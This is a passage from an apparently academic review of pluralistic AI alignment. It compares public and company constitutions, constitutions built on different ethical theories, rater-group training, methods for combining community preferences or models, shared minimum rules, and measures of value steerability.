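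The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the results into a constitution in four steps:

1. Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or impossible to achieve through a constitution, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275.
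2. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by how widely both groups agreed with it.
3. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them for a judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final text had 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58.

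The score in the second step is called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s).

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s, and Π means that these probabilities are multiplied across groups. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72 and narrowly fail. One with 95 and 30 per cent would score 0.285 and fail, even if the first group were so large that most participants agreed.

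The formula gives each group something close to a veto, so Caputo's description of the process as a kind of majority rule is accurate only for people who are outvoted within their own group. Members of the disability organisation would have that protection only if the software had put them in a group of their own, and it found just two groups in the sample.

The formula also removed the main disagreements. For example, it rejected both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The experiment therefore compares a company's principles with principles that most Americans in the sample accepted, rather than comparing two communities that want opposite things.

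Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public text placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. One of its principles favours the response that is most "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Both texts appear in full in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The company's text has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, while the public text has nothing specific on this. The company's text ends with 15 principles about threats to humanity or an AI system's own desires, power and identity, and the public text has only a few on these subjects. Some of the public principles are very vague, such as the one favouring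 the "most worthwhile" response.

### How the public and company models compared

The researchers trained one model on each constitution, using Bai and colleagues' procedure. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time. They had the same pretraining, human helpfulness labels, prompts, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).

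| Measure | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (per cent correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (per cent correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use a chess-style scale based on people's choices between models, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while an earlier account of the experiment, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), reports no significant difference.

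The clearest result came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic describes the overall difference as small. The principle on disability may explain part of the difference. But BBQ uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that is simply more willing to say it can't tell would also appear less biased.

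The public model declined to answer more often than the other model on OpinionQA, which the researchers used to compare the models' answers with those of Americans across the political spectrum. Its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to refusals, which probably came from the principles on impartiality. Americans had asked for an AI system that doesn't take sides, so similarity to their own answers is a poor measure of whether they got what they wanted.

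The two models sometimes gave very different answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists believe it was real, while the company model refused to answer. However, two of the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

Anthropic says that using the same training prompts for both models was "likely a mistake". If few prompts concern disability, a judge can rarely apply a principle about it. Anthropic also reports that early versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for their earlier harmful answers. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training, which changed the models' behaviour more visibly than the choice of constitution did.

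Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. Kyrychenko and colleagues later identified this as a gap in the research, so they tested individual principles.

### Four ethical theories in a small model

Constitutions can differ much more if they disagree on a basic question. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Three represent major ethical theories. The fourth, the subordinate constitution, adapts Aristotle's account of a natural slave to an assistant that serves humanity.

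To check the texts, the researchers removed the labels and introductions, then had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rate each text ten times. The judges scored the virtuous and subordinate texts on both of Aristotle's ideas, and the other two texts on both consequentialism and deontology. The table gives the average scores out of 10, with Claude's first.

| Constitution | Main idea | Fit with its own theory | Fit with the other theory in the pair |
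|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | The assistant acts on its own good judgement, honesty and sense of justice. | 8.0, 7.5 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| Subordinate | Humans set the goals, and the assistant carries them out. | 9.0, 9.0 | 3.0, 2.0 |
| Consequentialist | The right action is the one with the best results. | 10.0, 10.0 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| Deontological | Some actions are wrong whatever their results. | 10.0, 10.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

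The scores confirm that the texts in each pair differ in the intended way. They don't measure how much the virtuous text resembles the deontological one, because no judge compared those two. The judges' task may also have been easy, since the published articles contain words such as "consequentialism".

Del Pinal and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B to be helpful, without any safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. For each constitution, a much larger model, Hermes 3, critiqued and revised the Mistral model's answers, and the researchers trained a new model on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. This method corresponds to the first stage of Constitutional AI and uses no reward model or reinforcement learning.

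The revised answers often refused the same request for different reasons. When the request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the consequentialist answer warned of harm to the colleague and the team, and the deontological answer said that every person has a dignity nobody may violate. The virtuous answer cited the model's own principles of honesty and integrity, and the subordinate answer mentioned the values that keep a workplace healthy.

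For each constitution, the researchers trained one model on many kinds of harmful request, one on harassment only, and one on illegal activities only. They removed anything about chemical or biological weapons from the harassment requests, and misinformation from the illegal-activity requests, so that they could test the models on a subject missing from their safety training. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that were harmful.

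| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment training, all requests | Illegal-activity training, all requests | Harassment training, chemical and biological requests | Illegal-activity training, misinformation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
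| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |

Every model was far safer than the one it started from, even on subjects it had not trained on. Del Pinal and colleagues call this emergent alignment. Earlier research had found the reverse: training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general. Del Pinal and colleagues explain both results with the hypothesis that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out one of them.

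The ranking of the constitutions depended on the training data. The virtuous model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after harassment training. For the constitutions other than the subordinate one, the choice of training requests also mattered more than the choice of theory. After harassment training, the virtuous, consequentialist and deontological models' rates of harmful answers differed by at most 4.3 percentage points. Training on illegal activities instead of harassment lowered those rates by 5 to 13 points.

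### Similar refusals, different ethical views

HarmBench measures only whether a model refuses, so models with different ethical views can get the same score. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore asked every model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics. Claude Sonnet 4 classified each reply as supporting the theory in question, opposing it or being ambiguous. The table gives the percentage of supportive replies for the starting model and for each model with broad training.

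| Theory | Starting model | Virtuous | Subordinate | Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 93 | 90 | 42 | 72 | 80 |
| Deference to authority | 57 | 45 | 33 | 43 | 53 |
| Utilitarianism | 61 | 59 | 25 | 82 | 16 |
| Deontology | 63 | 69 | 30 | 13 | 63 |

The consequentialist and deontological models differed by only 1.5 percentage points on HarmBench, but by 66 points in their support for utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism. None of the training examples asked about ethical theories, so the models generalised from the reasons in their refusals.

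The table also shows why the starting model matters. The virtuous model supported virtue ethics 90 per cent of the time, but the starting model had done so 93 per cent of the time. To account for this, the researchers calculated a score that they call constitutional voice:

V = (change in support for the model's own theory) − (average change for the other three).

For the consequentialist model, support for utilitarianism rose by 21 points and support for the other theories fell by an average of 28.1 points, giving a score of 49.1 (21 + 28.1). The deontological model scored 20.4 and the virtuous model −0.4.

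The score can mislead if read alone. The deontological model's support for deontology did not change, so its score of 20.4 comes entirely from lower support for the other theories. The subordinate model scored 16.7 even though its support for deference fell by 23 points, because its support for the other theories fell further. It had mostly learned to avoid taking a position. It openly opposed deference in only 5 per cent of its replies and hardly ever opposed the other theories either.

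After narrow training, the deontological models scored 37.5 on average, the consequentialist ones 33.9, and the virtuous and subordinate ones under 4. This is good evidence that two constitutions with opposing principles can give the same small model different stated views, but there is less evidence that they change what it does. The training answers were full of phrases such as "categorical moral prohibitions", which a model can learn to repeat without applying the theory to a difficult case.

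The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was not always consistent either. After harassment training, the consequentialist and deontological models both gave replies that endorsed developing a virtuous character, and each reply justified this by the model's own theory. The judge counted only the deontological reply as support for virtue ethics.

### An earlier comparison in medicine

Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, compared four constitutions without training a model. One copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor and another played a patient. A third copy gave the doctor feedback based on a constitution, and the doctor then repeated the conversation with that feedback in its prompt. The most detailed constitution described best practice in communicating with patients, one covered only empathy, one specified only that the feedback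 was for a doctor, and one gave no guidance.

In comparisons by 215 people, the detailed constitution did best at building a relationship with patients, involving them in decisions and responding to their feelings. It made no clear difference to gathering or giving information. It did worse than no guidance at making sure patients knew how to look after their health, although it has a section on this. The doctor's replies were limited to 50 words, so sympathy may have replaced instructions.

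Each constitution produced only two conversations, eight in total. The 215 raters measured the quality of those eight fairly precisely, but their ratings could not show whether another conversation under the same constitution would have gone the same way.

### Changing the raters instead of the text

Researchers can run a similar experiment with human feedback by training models on ratings from different groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People rated the same answer differently in about 85 per cent of cases. Men rated answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did.

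The researchers trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, but not on ratings from Americans and Germans. They repeated each comparison with seven base models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. They also varied the technical design. The table shows the average gap between the trained models, where 0.05 is about five percentage points.

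| Comparison | Quality measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Ratings from White or Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Ratings from women or men | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point rating scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings kept or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings kept or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |
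| DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

Toxicity depended more on how disagreement was handled and whether DPO or GRPO was used than on whether the ratings came from women or men. The effect of the rating scale was not clearly larger than that of the rater group. Ali and colleagues report that the five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than the two-point scale, but the reductions were 0.242 and 0.198, an absolute difference of 0.044.

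Some of the larger gaps may reflect the amount of training data. If raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the 1,761 answers, requiring unanimity left only about 260 to train on. Majority voting also reduces several ratings of an answer to one.

The group effects were small but matched the differences in the original ratings. Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and the models trained on women's ratings became less toxic. Opinions also varied widely within each group, so a model trained on women's ratings learned from many different views. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

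Ali and colleagues treat lower toxicity as better for everyone, so their results don't show which group got the model it wanted. People who find the same answer less toxic than others do might be happy with a model that changed less.

### Why small differences are hard to read

If two constitutions produce similar models, one reason may be that they rarely lead to different labels. Suppose half of their principles match, and on the other half the judge still picks the same answer 80 per cent of the time. Switching constitutions would then change only 10 per cent of the judge's labels. In Bai and colleagues' original mixture of AI and human labels, about 57 per cent came from the judge, so fewer than 6 per cent of all labels would change.

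The models may also be similar because they share a base model. Training can't add much support for virtue ethics to a model that already supports it 93 per cent of the time. A base model with a strong leaning may need more than 500 examples to move away from it, so a constitution could look ineffective because the model was trained on too few examples.

A shared judge can also hide differences between constitutions. Hermes 3 wrote the revisions for all four ethical constitutions, and a single judge normally labels the data for every constitution in such experiments. If that judge interprets "access" as better buses, it will do so for both the disability organisation and the residents' association, and their models will be more alike than the two communities intended.

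Finally, the test may not detect differences between the models. The ethical models looked nearly the same until someone asked about their reasons. A mathematics benchmark can show that a new constitution didn't harm a model's abilities, but not whether the model respects people with disabilities.

### Controls that would separate the causes

Each explanation calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
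|---|---|---|
| Overlapping principles | Members of each community label the same pairs of answers by their own constitution. | The two communities' labels are nearly the same. |
| Shared base model | Test the base model first, then repeat the experiment with another one. | The trait was already present, or the gap appears only with the other base model. |
| Shared judge | Compare the judge's labels with those of community members. | Members' labels differ between constitutions, but the judge's do not. |
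| Insensitive test | Train another model on the opposite of one principle. | The models' answers plainly differ, but their test scores do not. |
| Chance | Train several models on each constitution with different random seeds. | Models with the same constitution differ as much as models with different ones. |

Models trained with the same random seed, as the public and company models were, can still differ by chance, because even a trivial change in the labels can send training in a slightly different direction. Suppose two models trained on the disability organisation's constitution favour taxis in 62 and 70 per cent of their answers, and two trained on the association's constitution favour them in 58 and 66 per cent. The averages differ by four points, but models trained on the same constitution differ by eight, so the experiment gives little reason to attribute the four-point difference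 to the constitutions.

Another useful comparison is a model trained on a reworded version of the same constitution. If rewording changes the model as much as switching to the association's text does, the difference between the models may come from the wording rather than the values. Researchers can also put the constitution in the base model's prompt to see whether training adds anything beyond prompting.

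Researchers could first collect questions on which members of the two communities disagree, then train on some of them and keep the rest for testing. They could also keep general safety prompts in the mixture to check for side effects. Community members could then judge the new answers without knowing which model wrote them.

These checks multiply the number of models, so two constitutions, two base models, two judges and three random seeds already require 24. This is practical at a small scale, since Del Pinal and colleagues estimate that all their models take only a few hours to train on one graphics card. Repeating the full Constitutional AI procedure on a large model would take far more resources, and Anthropic reports that even its 2023 experiment depended on close help from the method's original developers.

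## Combining several constitutions or community models

A city that has trained a separate model for each community still has to decide which model answers each resident. It also needs a way to produce a single answer for everyone, such as a leaflet about the car-free streets. Developers can combine value systems by combining the judges' scores, by combining the models' trained weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves), or by choosing a model for each request. They can combine scores before training or at run time.

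| Where the values meet | What the developer stores | What happens when a request arrives | How a new community joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' scores, before training | One model | The model answers as usual. | Its judge scores answers, and the developer retrains the model. |
| Judges' scores, at run time | One model and a scorer for each juror | The model writes several answers, and the scorers vote. | The developer fits new scorers to some of its members' choices. |
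| Trained weights | One trained copy of the model per community | Software averages the copies in chosen proportions, and the result answers. | The developer trains one more copy from the same starting point. |
| Choice of model, at run time | A large model and a small one per community | The small models comment, and the large one writes the answer. | The developer trains one more small model. |

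### Three winners from the same scores

Suppose the residents' association, a cycling club and the disability organisation each have a judge that scores answers about the streets from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Association | Cycling club | Disability organisation | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, no motor traffic | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Y, taxis at certain hours | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
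| Z, taxis and members' cars at any time | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4.3 | 2 |

Averaging the scores selects X. Comparing each option's lowest score, to protect the worst-off community, selects Y. Sending the request only to the disability organisation's judge selects Z.

Each result suits a different use. A council that has to write one traffic rule for everyone has good reason to consider Y, while a member of the disability organisation who wants help with a letter to the council needs Z.

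The mean and the lowest score both assume that the judges use the scale the same way. A judge that never gave more than 3 would have the lowest score on nearly every answer, so the protective rule would almost always use that judge's score. Rankings avoid this problem but ignore how much a community dislikes an answer. Two of the three judges rank X first, so X would win a majority vote however badly it served the third community.

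### Why an average cannot be steered

If the developer trains on the mean, the reward model learns from 6.3, 6.0 and 4.3, and the policy learns to give X. Averaging discards the separate scores, so training would reward X even if a prompt asked for the disability organisation's view, because the mean is the same whichever view the prompt requests.

The developer could give the disability organisation more weight. If its share is *w* and the other two communities split the rest equally, the averages are 9 − 8*w* for X, 6 for Y and 2 + 7*w* for Z. X wins when *w* is below 37.5 per cent, Z wins when it is above about 57 per cent, and Y wins in between. But each value of *w* produces one answer for everybody, and changing it requires another training run. For the model to be steerable, the community has to be an input, whether as a value statement in the prompt, a set of proportions or a choice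 of model.

A learned reward can also be worse than an average of the communities' scores. An average never ranks an answer below one that every community likes less, but *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) cites proofs that a linear reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, can do so even when optimally trained. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train the policy directly on comparisons instead of compressing preferences into a score. These methods have better theoretical guarantees for people's overall welfare, but they don't by themselves let a user choose a perspective.

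### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) built the protective rule into training. The method works even when nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. In a test with two kinds of simulated user, every user was in the right group after four rounds.

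The policy is then trained to maximise

min_u E[r_u(x, y)],

where r_u is group u's reward for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The full formula also includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to please that group.

Because the rule uses average scores, it can rank a random mixture above a compromise. If Y scored 5 with everyone instead of 6, a policy that gave X 47 per cent of the time and Z 53 per cent would average about 5.3 with each community. The rule would rank this policy above Y, although any single resident might get the answer they liked least.

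Chakraborty and colleagues used three pairs of simulated groups to compare their method with training on a single reward. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the starting model. Where the groups differed in size, the larger one is listed first.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, equal groups (per cent) | Single reward, ten to one (per cent) | Max-min (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
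| 1 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 | 57.5, 60.0 |
| 2 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 | 54.5, 56.0 |
| 3 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |

The smaller group clearly did badly when it was outnumbered ten to one. But the max-min model appears to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the first column of results, where the differences are smaller. Each test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers.

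Concentrating on the worst-off group can also leave that group with a lower score than another rule would. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several rules for combining groups' rewards. In one setting, the min rule scored 0.99 on a fairness index where 1 means equal rewards for all groups, but the worst-served group's alignment score was only about 0.28. A rule with adaptive weights scored slightly lower on fairness, at 0.97, but raised that group's alignment score to about 0.31.

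One possible reason, *APPA* (2026) suggests, is that the min rule uses only the worst-off group's reward at each step, and learning may stall once that group improves. Its method gives every group some weight, with more for groups that have been poorly served, and returns to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal.

### Mixing trained weights

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postponed the choice until after training. They trained one copy of a model for each reward and averaged the copies' weights:

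θ = Σ_i λ_i θ_i.

Here θ_i is the weights of copy i, and the proportions λ_i add up to one. A city could use only the disability organisation's copy for a member's letter and an equal mix of all the copies for a leaflet. The mixture takes no more compute to run than a single model.

This can work for copies of the same pretrained model, because their weights stay close together during further training, but it doesn't work for networks trained separately from scratch. Rame and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a mixture scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the copies' scores, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. Suppose one copy always gives answer X and another always gives Z. Under the hypothesis, an equal mixture should score at least 5.5 with the association and the cycling club, and at least 5 with the disability organisation. Y would score 6 with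 all three, but the hypothesis doesn't imply that the mixture will give Y.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of LLaMA-7B to summarise news, one rewarded for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. Mixing the two models gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as many separate training runs on different blends of the two rewards.

Those rewards measured two kinds of quality that most readers want, whereas communities may want opposite things. *VC-Soup* (2026) addresses the interference that conflicting values cause when developers merge models, by training each copy only on examples that are consistent across the values. This improved the merged models, but for the taxi question, it could remove the examples that show what the communities disagree about.

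The theory behind the soups also assumes that a user's preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards. A community that treats access as a requirement and refuses to trade it for quieter streets doesn't fit that assumption.

### Community models that comment on each question

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, left the main model unchanged and gave it advisers. They trained six copies of Mistral-7B on news and social media posts with left-wing, centrist and right-wing leanings. The copies learned from what people in each community write, so nobody had to draft a constitution. The large model uses their comments in one of three ways, matching the three kinds of pluralism:

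- **Overton:** All six models comment on the question, and the large model summarises the comments in one answer.
- **Steerable:** The large model picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group and bases its answer on it.
- **Distributional:** The large model works out its answer probabilities separately with each comment, then averages them according to each community's share of the population.

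The table shows results with ChatGPT as the large model. It includes Value Kaleidoscope and OpinionQA, the datasets that Zhang, McKeown and Muresan later used.

| Test | No special instruction | Prompted for diverse views | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (per cent correct) | 60.0 | 65.9 | 73.0 |
| OpinionQA (per cent correct) | 53.1 | 48.9 | 56.4 |
| Distance from countries' survey answers (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

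Feng and colleagues also tested adding models for new communities. A model trained on Asian cultural texts brought the system's answers 5.2 per cent closer to survey results from Japan and India, and one trained on African texts brought them 6.7 per cent closer to results from Nigeria and Kenya. Neither addition harmed the results for other countries.

On average, though, the final summarised answer reflected only 51 per cent of the communities' comments, so a community can have its own model and still be left out. About a third of the answer's sentences came from the large model alone.

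In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested the method on health questions, where it did much worse. Their dataset has 13,601 situations, such as refusing a vaccination, and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. The Overton test measured the share of relevant values that an answer covered for each situation. These are the results for four of the eight post-trained models.

| Large model | No special instruction (per cent) | Prompted for diverse views (per cent) | Modular Pluralism (per cent) |
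|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 |

Asking for diverse views beat Modular Pluralism with all eight post-trained models and with six of their eight base versions. Simple prompting also usually did better on steerability. Modular Pluralism was more competitive at matching population distributions, where it was sometimes the best method.

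Part of the coverage gap may come from the measure, which checks answers sentence by sentence and so favours long ones. With ChatGPT, Modular Pluralism's answers averaged five sentences, compared with almost twelve for the prompted ones. Human judges rated Modular Pluralism's answers more favourably than GPT-4 did, but they didn't clearly prefer them to the prompted ones either.

Much of the problem seems to come from the summarising step. Together, the six community models' comments covered about 48 per cent of the values, but the post-trained models' final answers covered only 15 to 25 per cent. Shetty and colleagues attribute this drop to a bias towards comments in certain positions. They also replaced the community models with six copies of Mistral-7B that had no extra training, each told to play a relevant role. These copies' comments covered 44 per cent of the values, so training the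 community models added little for health questions. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes a later method built around such roles.

All these results come from models several generations old. Newer models may summarise more faithfully, but they may also need less help from community models.

### Voting rules that can be changed

Freedman (2026) argues in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that developers should combine preferences through an explicit procedure that people can inspect and adjust, because training on pooled feedback leaves the rule for combining preferences implicit in the reward model. She also wants systems to adapt as a society's values change, without being retrained.

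Her proposal has three stages:

1. The developer trains a few shared reward functions and represents each person by a short list of weights on them.
2. When a request arrives, the language model writes several answers. A jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. New jurors compare some pairs of answers, and the developer fits only their weights. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

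This makes it easy to add a community or change the rule. A jury drawn from all three communities in the taxi example would probably choose X, while one drawn only from the disability organisation would choose Z. But the jury can choose only among the answers it receives, as with comparative regression.

Freedman illustrated the method with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. She tried the Borda count and three other rules:

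- Plurality counts first choices.
- Instant runoff eliminates the weakest answers in turn.
- Copeland's method counts head-to-head wins.

The four voting rules (plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and Copeland's method) agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the juries were mixed. The experiment used 200 random juries of each kind. On marriage, the sixteenth-century jury's favourite answer won most often among mixed juries under plurality (47 per cent of juries) and instant runoff (41 per cent). The twentieth-century jury's favourite won most often under the Borda count (70 per cent) and Copeland's method (80 per cent).

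The choice of voting rule thus mattered most where the jurors disagreed most, which supports Freedman's case for making that choice openly. But the experiment used only three questions, and she set the jurors' values by hand, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show what real communities would choose. She prefers instant runoff because language models often write several near-identical answers, which would split their supporters' votes under plurality.

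Replacing old jurors also involves a trade-off. If a population's values move by at most δ between rounds of recruitment, a jury drawn from the last ω rounds is out of date by at most (ω − 1)δ/2 on average. With five rounds, this bound is 2δ. Keeping fewer rounds makes the jury more current but smaller, so it may represent the population less accurately.

### Rules that hold for every community

Feng and colleagues warn that someone could add a community model trained on hateful posts to their system. A developer therefore needs a shared set of rules for refusing some requests, whichever community makes them.

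Beltoft and colleagues propose fixing two kinds of provision from the start: commitments based on human rights, and hard constraints that every deployed system must respect. Other provisions would stay open to revision. In the car-free streets example, a city might rule out any advice that would lead to ambulances being blocked, but let communities differ over taxis.

It is harder to say who should set the minimum. One option is to include only what every group accepts, as Huang and colleagues tried to do with their public constitution. Caputo points out that the experiment's two groups of participants disagreed about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. A minimum based on consensus would leave that protection out, even though a minority may need it most. Human rights law offers protection regardless of how participants vote, but somebody still has to interpret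 the law.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) favours consociation, an old form of government in which distinct communities voluntarily join a common body that must protect their members' needs. Under it, the disability organisation would help write the minimum instead of receiving it from a company. But somebody would first have to decide which groups count as communities and who speaks for them. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that no participatory process can authorise its own designers, and they ask designers to disclose who gave them their mandate. Their proposed record of minority positions would also let outsiders notice if the same community loses at every revision.

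The developer should apply the shared minimum as a filter before comparing the communities' scores. Suppose answer Z tells drivers to wait in the ambulance lane. A judge for the shared minimum gives Z a 3 and the other two answers an 8, and the pass mark is 5. The filter removes Z, and the disability organisation gets Y, its next choice. If the developer instead made the minimum 20 per cent of the total score, Z would beat Y by 7.8 (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3) to 6.4 (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8), because the community's high score for this dangerous answer would outweigh its low score on the minimum.

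When several constitutions or models are combined, the final answer has to be checked. Checking the community models' comments isn't enough in Modular Pluralism, because the large model writes some of the sentences itself. For systems that mix the weights of several copies of a model, Rame and colleagues suggest that copies trained on carefully inspected rewards could set the limits of personalisation. But a mixture's average score doesn't guarantee that every answer passes the check.

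The judge that enforces the minimum also needs testing. Alloula and colleagues found that judges often applied what they had learned about safety instead of the policy in their prompt. Such a judge could enforce a broader minimum than the communities agreed on and block answers they had agreed to allow.

### Freedom beyond the minimum

One reason to leave communities free beyond that point is that a single global target obscures systematic differences between populations, as *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues. The paper also argues that adapting a model to each individual often requires a lot of data about that person. Communities are a practical level in between. They can also correct the default in their favour without first persuading a majority, which matters most to groups that developers have overlooked.

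Rame and colleagues repeat a warning that personalised models may reinforce people's biases, narrow the information they see and worsen polarisation. Shared rules about facts would limit this risk. For example, a religious community might want a model to discuss vaccination in terms of the community's own duties, and the model can do that while giving the same evidence about the vaccine's effects as it gives everyone else.

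Giving a community more freedom can also leave some of its members with less. Ali and colleagues found wide disagreement within every group of raters they studied, and a model that follows a group's majority could override dissenters much as a model trained on a pooled reward can override a minority. The problem is worse if software assigns people to a community based on their nationality or past choices. Developers can reduce it by letting each user choose a profile, switch to another or use none.

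The argument for freedom is also weaker when an answer affects people outside the community. The disability organisation can reasonably choose its own style of advice and arguments about taxis. But if the city uses a model to decide who may drive into the streets, the decisions also affect the association and the cycling club, so they should have a say in the values the model applies.

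## How far models move when asked to adopt other values

Letting residents choose a value profile achieves little if the model then answers much as it did before. Researchers have tested this by prompting finished models to act on other values and comparing the answers with the default ones. Most of these models are general-purpose assistants that weren't trained to switch between value systems, so the results show more about what prompting can achieve than about how well the training methods described so far would work.

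### Measuring a shift

In an invented example, a judge scores a model's answers on whether to let cars into the car-free streets for people with limited mobility, from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly in favour). Without a profile, the model averages +4. Researchers ask it for strong support (+8) in one conversation and strong opposition (−8) in another.

| Requested level | First answer | Tenth answer |
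|---|---|---|
| +8 | +7 | +6 |
| −8 | +1 | +3 |

The model's first answers moved three points from the default in each direction, but they missed the requested level by one point in the first conversation and by nine in the second. The model therefore looks equally steerable both ways if a test measures distance moved, but not if it measures arrival, meaning how close an answer comes to the requested level. The two directions also differed in persistence, meaning how much of the shift remained later in the conversation. By the tenth answer, the model had kept two of its three points towards support but only one of its three towards opposition.

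### A scale for the strength of a value

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) builds a scale from −10 to +10 for each of 32 values, including Schwartz's basic values, moral foundations such as loyalty, and duties and rights. It avoids asking a judge for a number directly, because models that rated the same text often disagreed on whether it supported or opposed a value.

Instead, they collected up to 10,000 texts for each value and had five language models compare them in pairs. They then gave each text the strength that best fit the comparisons, using the formula that links score gaps to preferences in a standard reward model, and rescaled the strengths to run from −10 to +10. For benevolence, which is concern for people close to you, a text about not helping an old woman up scores −7.5 and one about rescuing people from concentration camps scores +8.5.

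To score a new answer, a judge ranks it among five of these texts, then repeats this twice with other texts. The researchers then find the strength that best fits the three rankings. In a check with 25 people, the texts' scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average. Each value has its own scale, so a +5 for security may not be as strong as a +5 for benevolence.

### Raising and lowering a value

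Kim and colleagues gave ten models 500 questions about opinions and moral choices. The prompt told the model it was a person who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected something. The researchers sorted the models into three groups by how far their answers moved.

| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Weakly steerable | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Moderately steerable | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1 |
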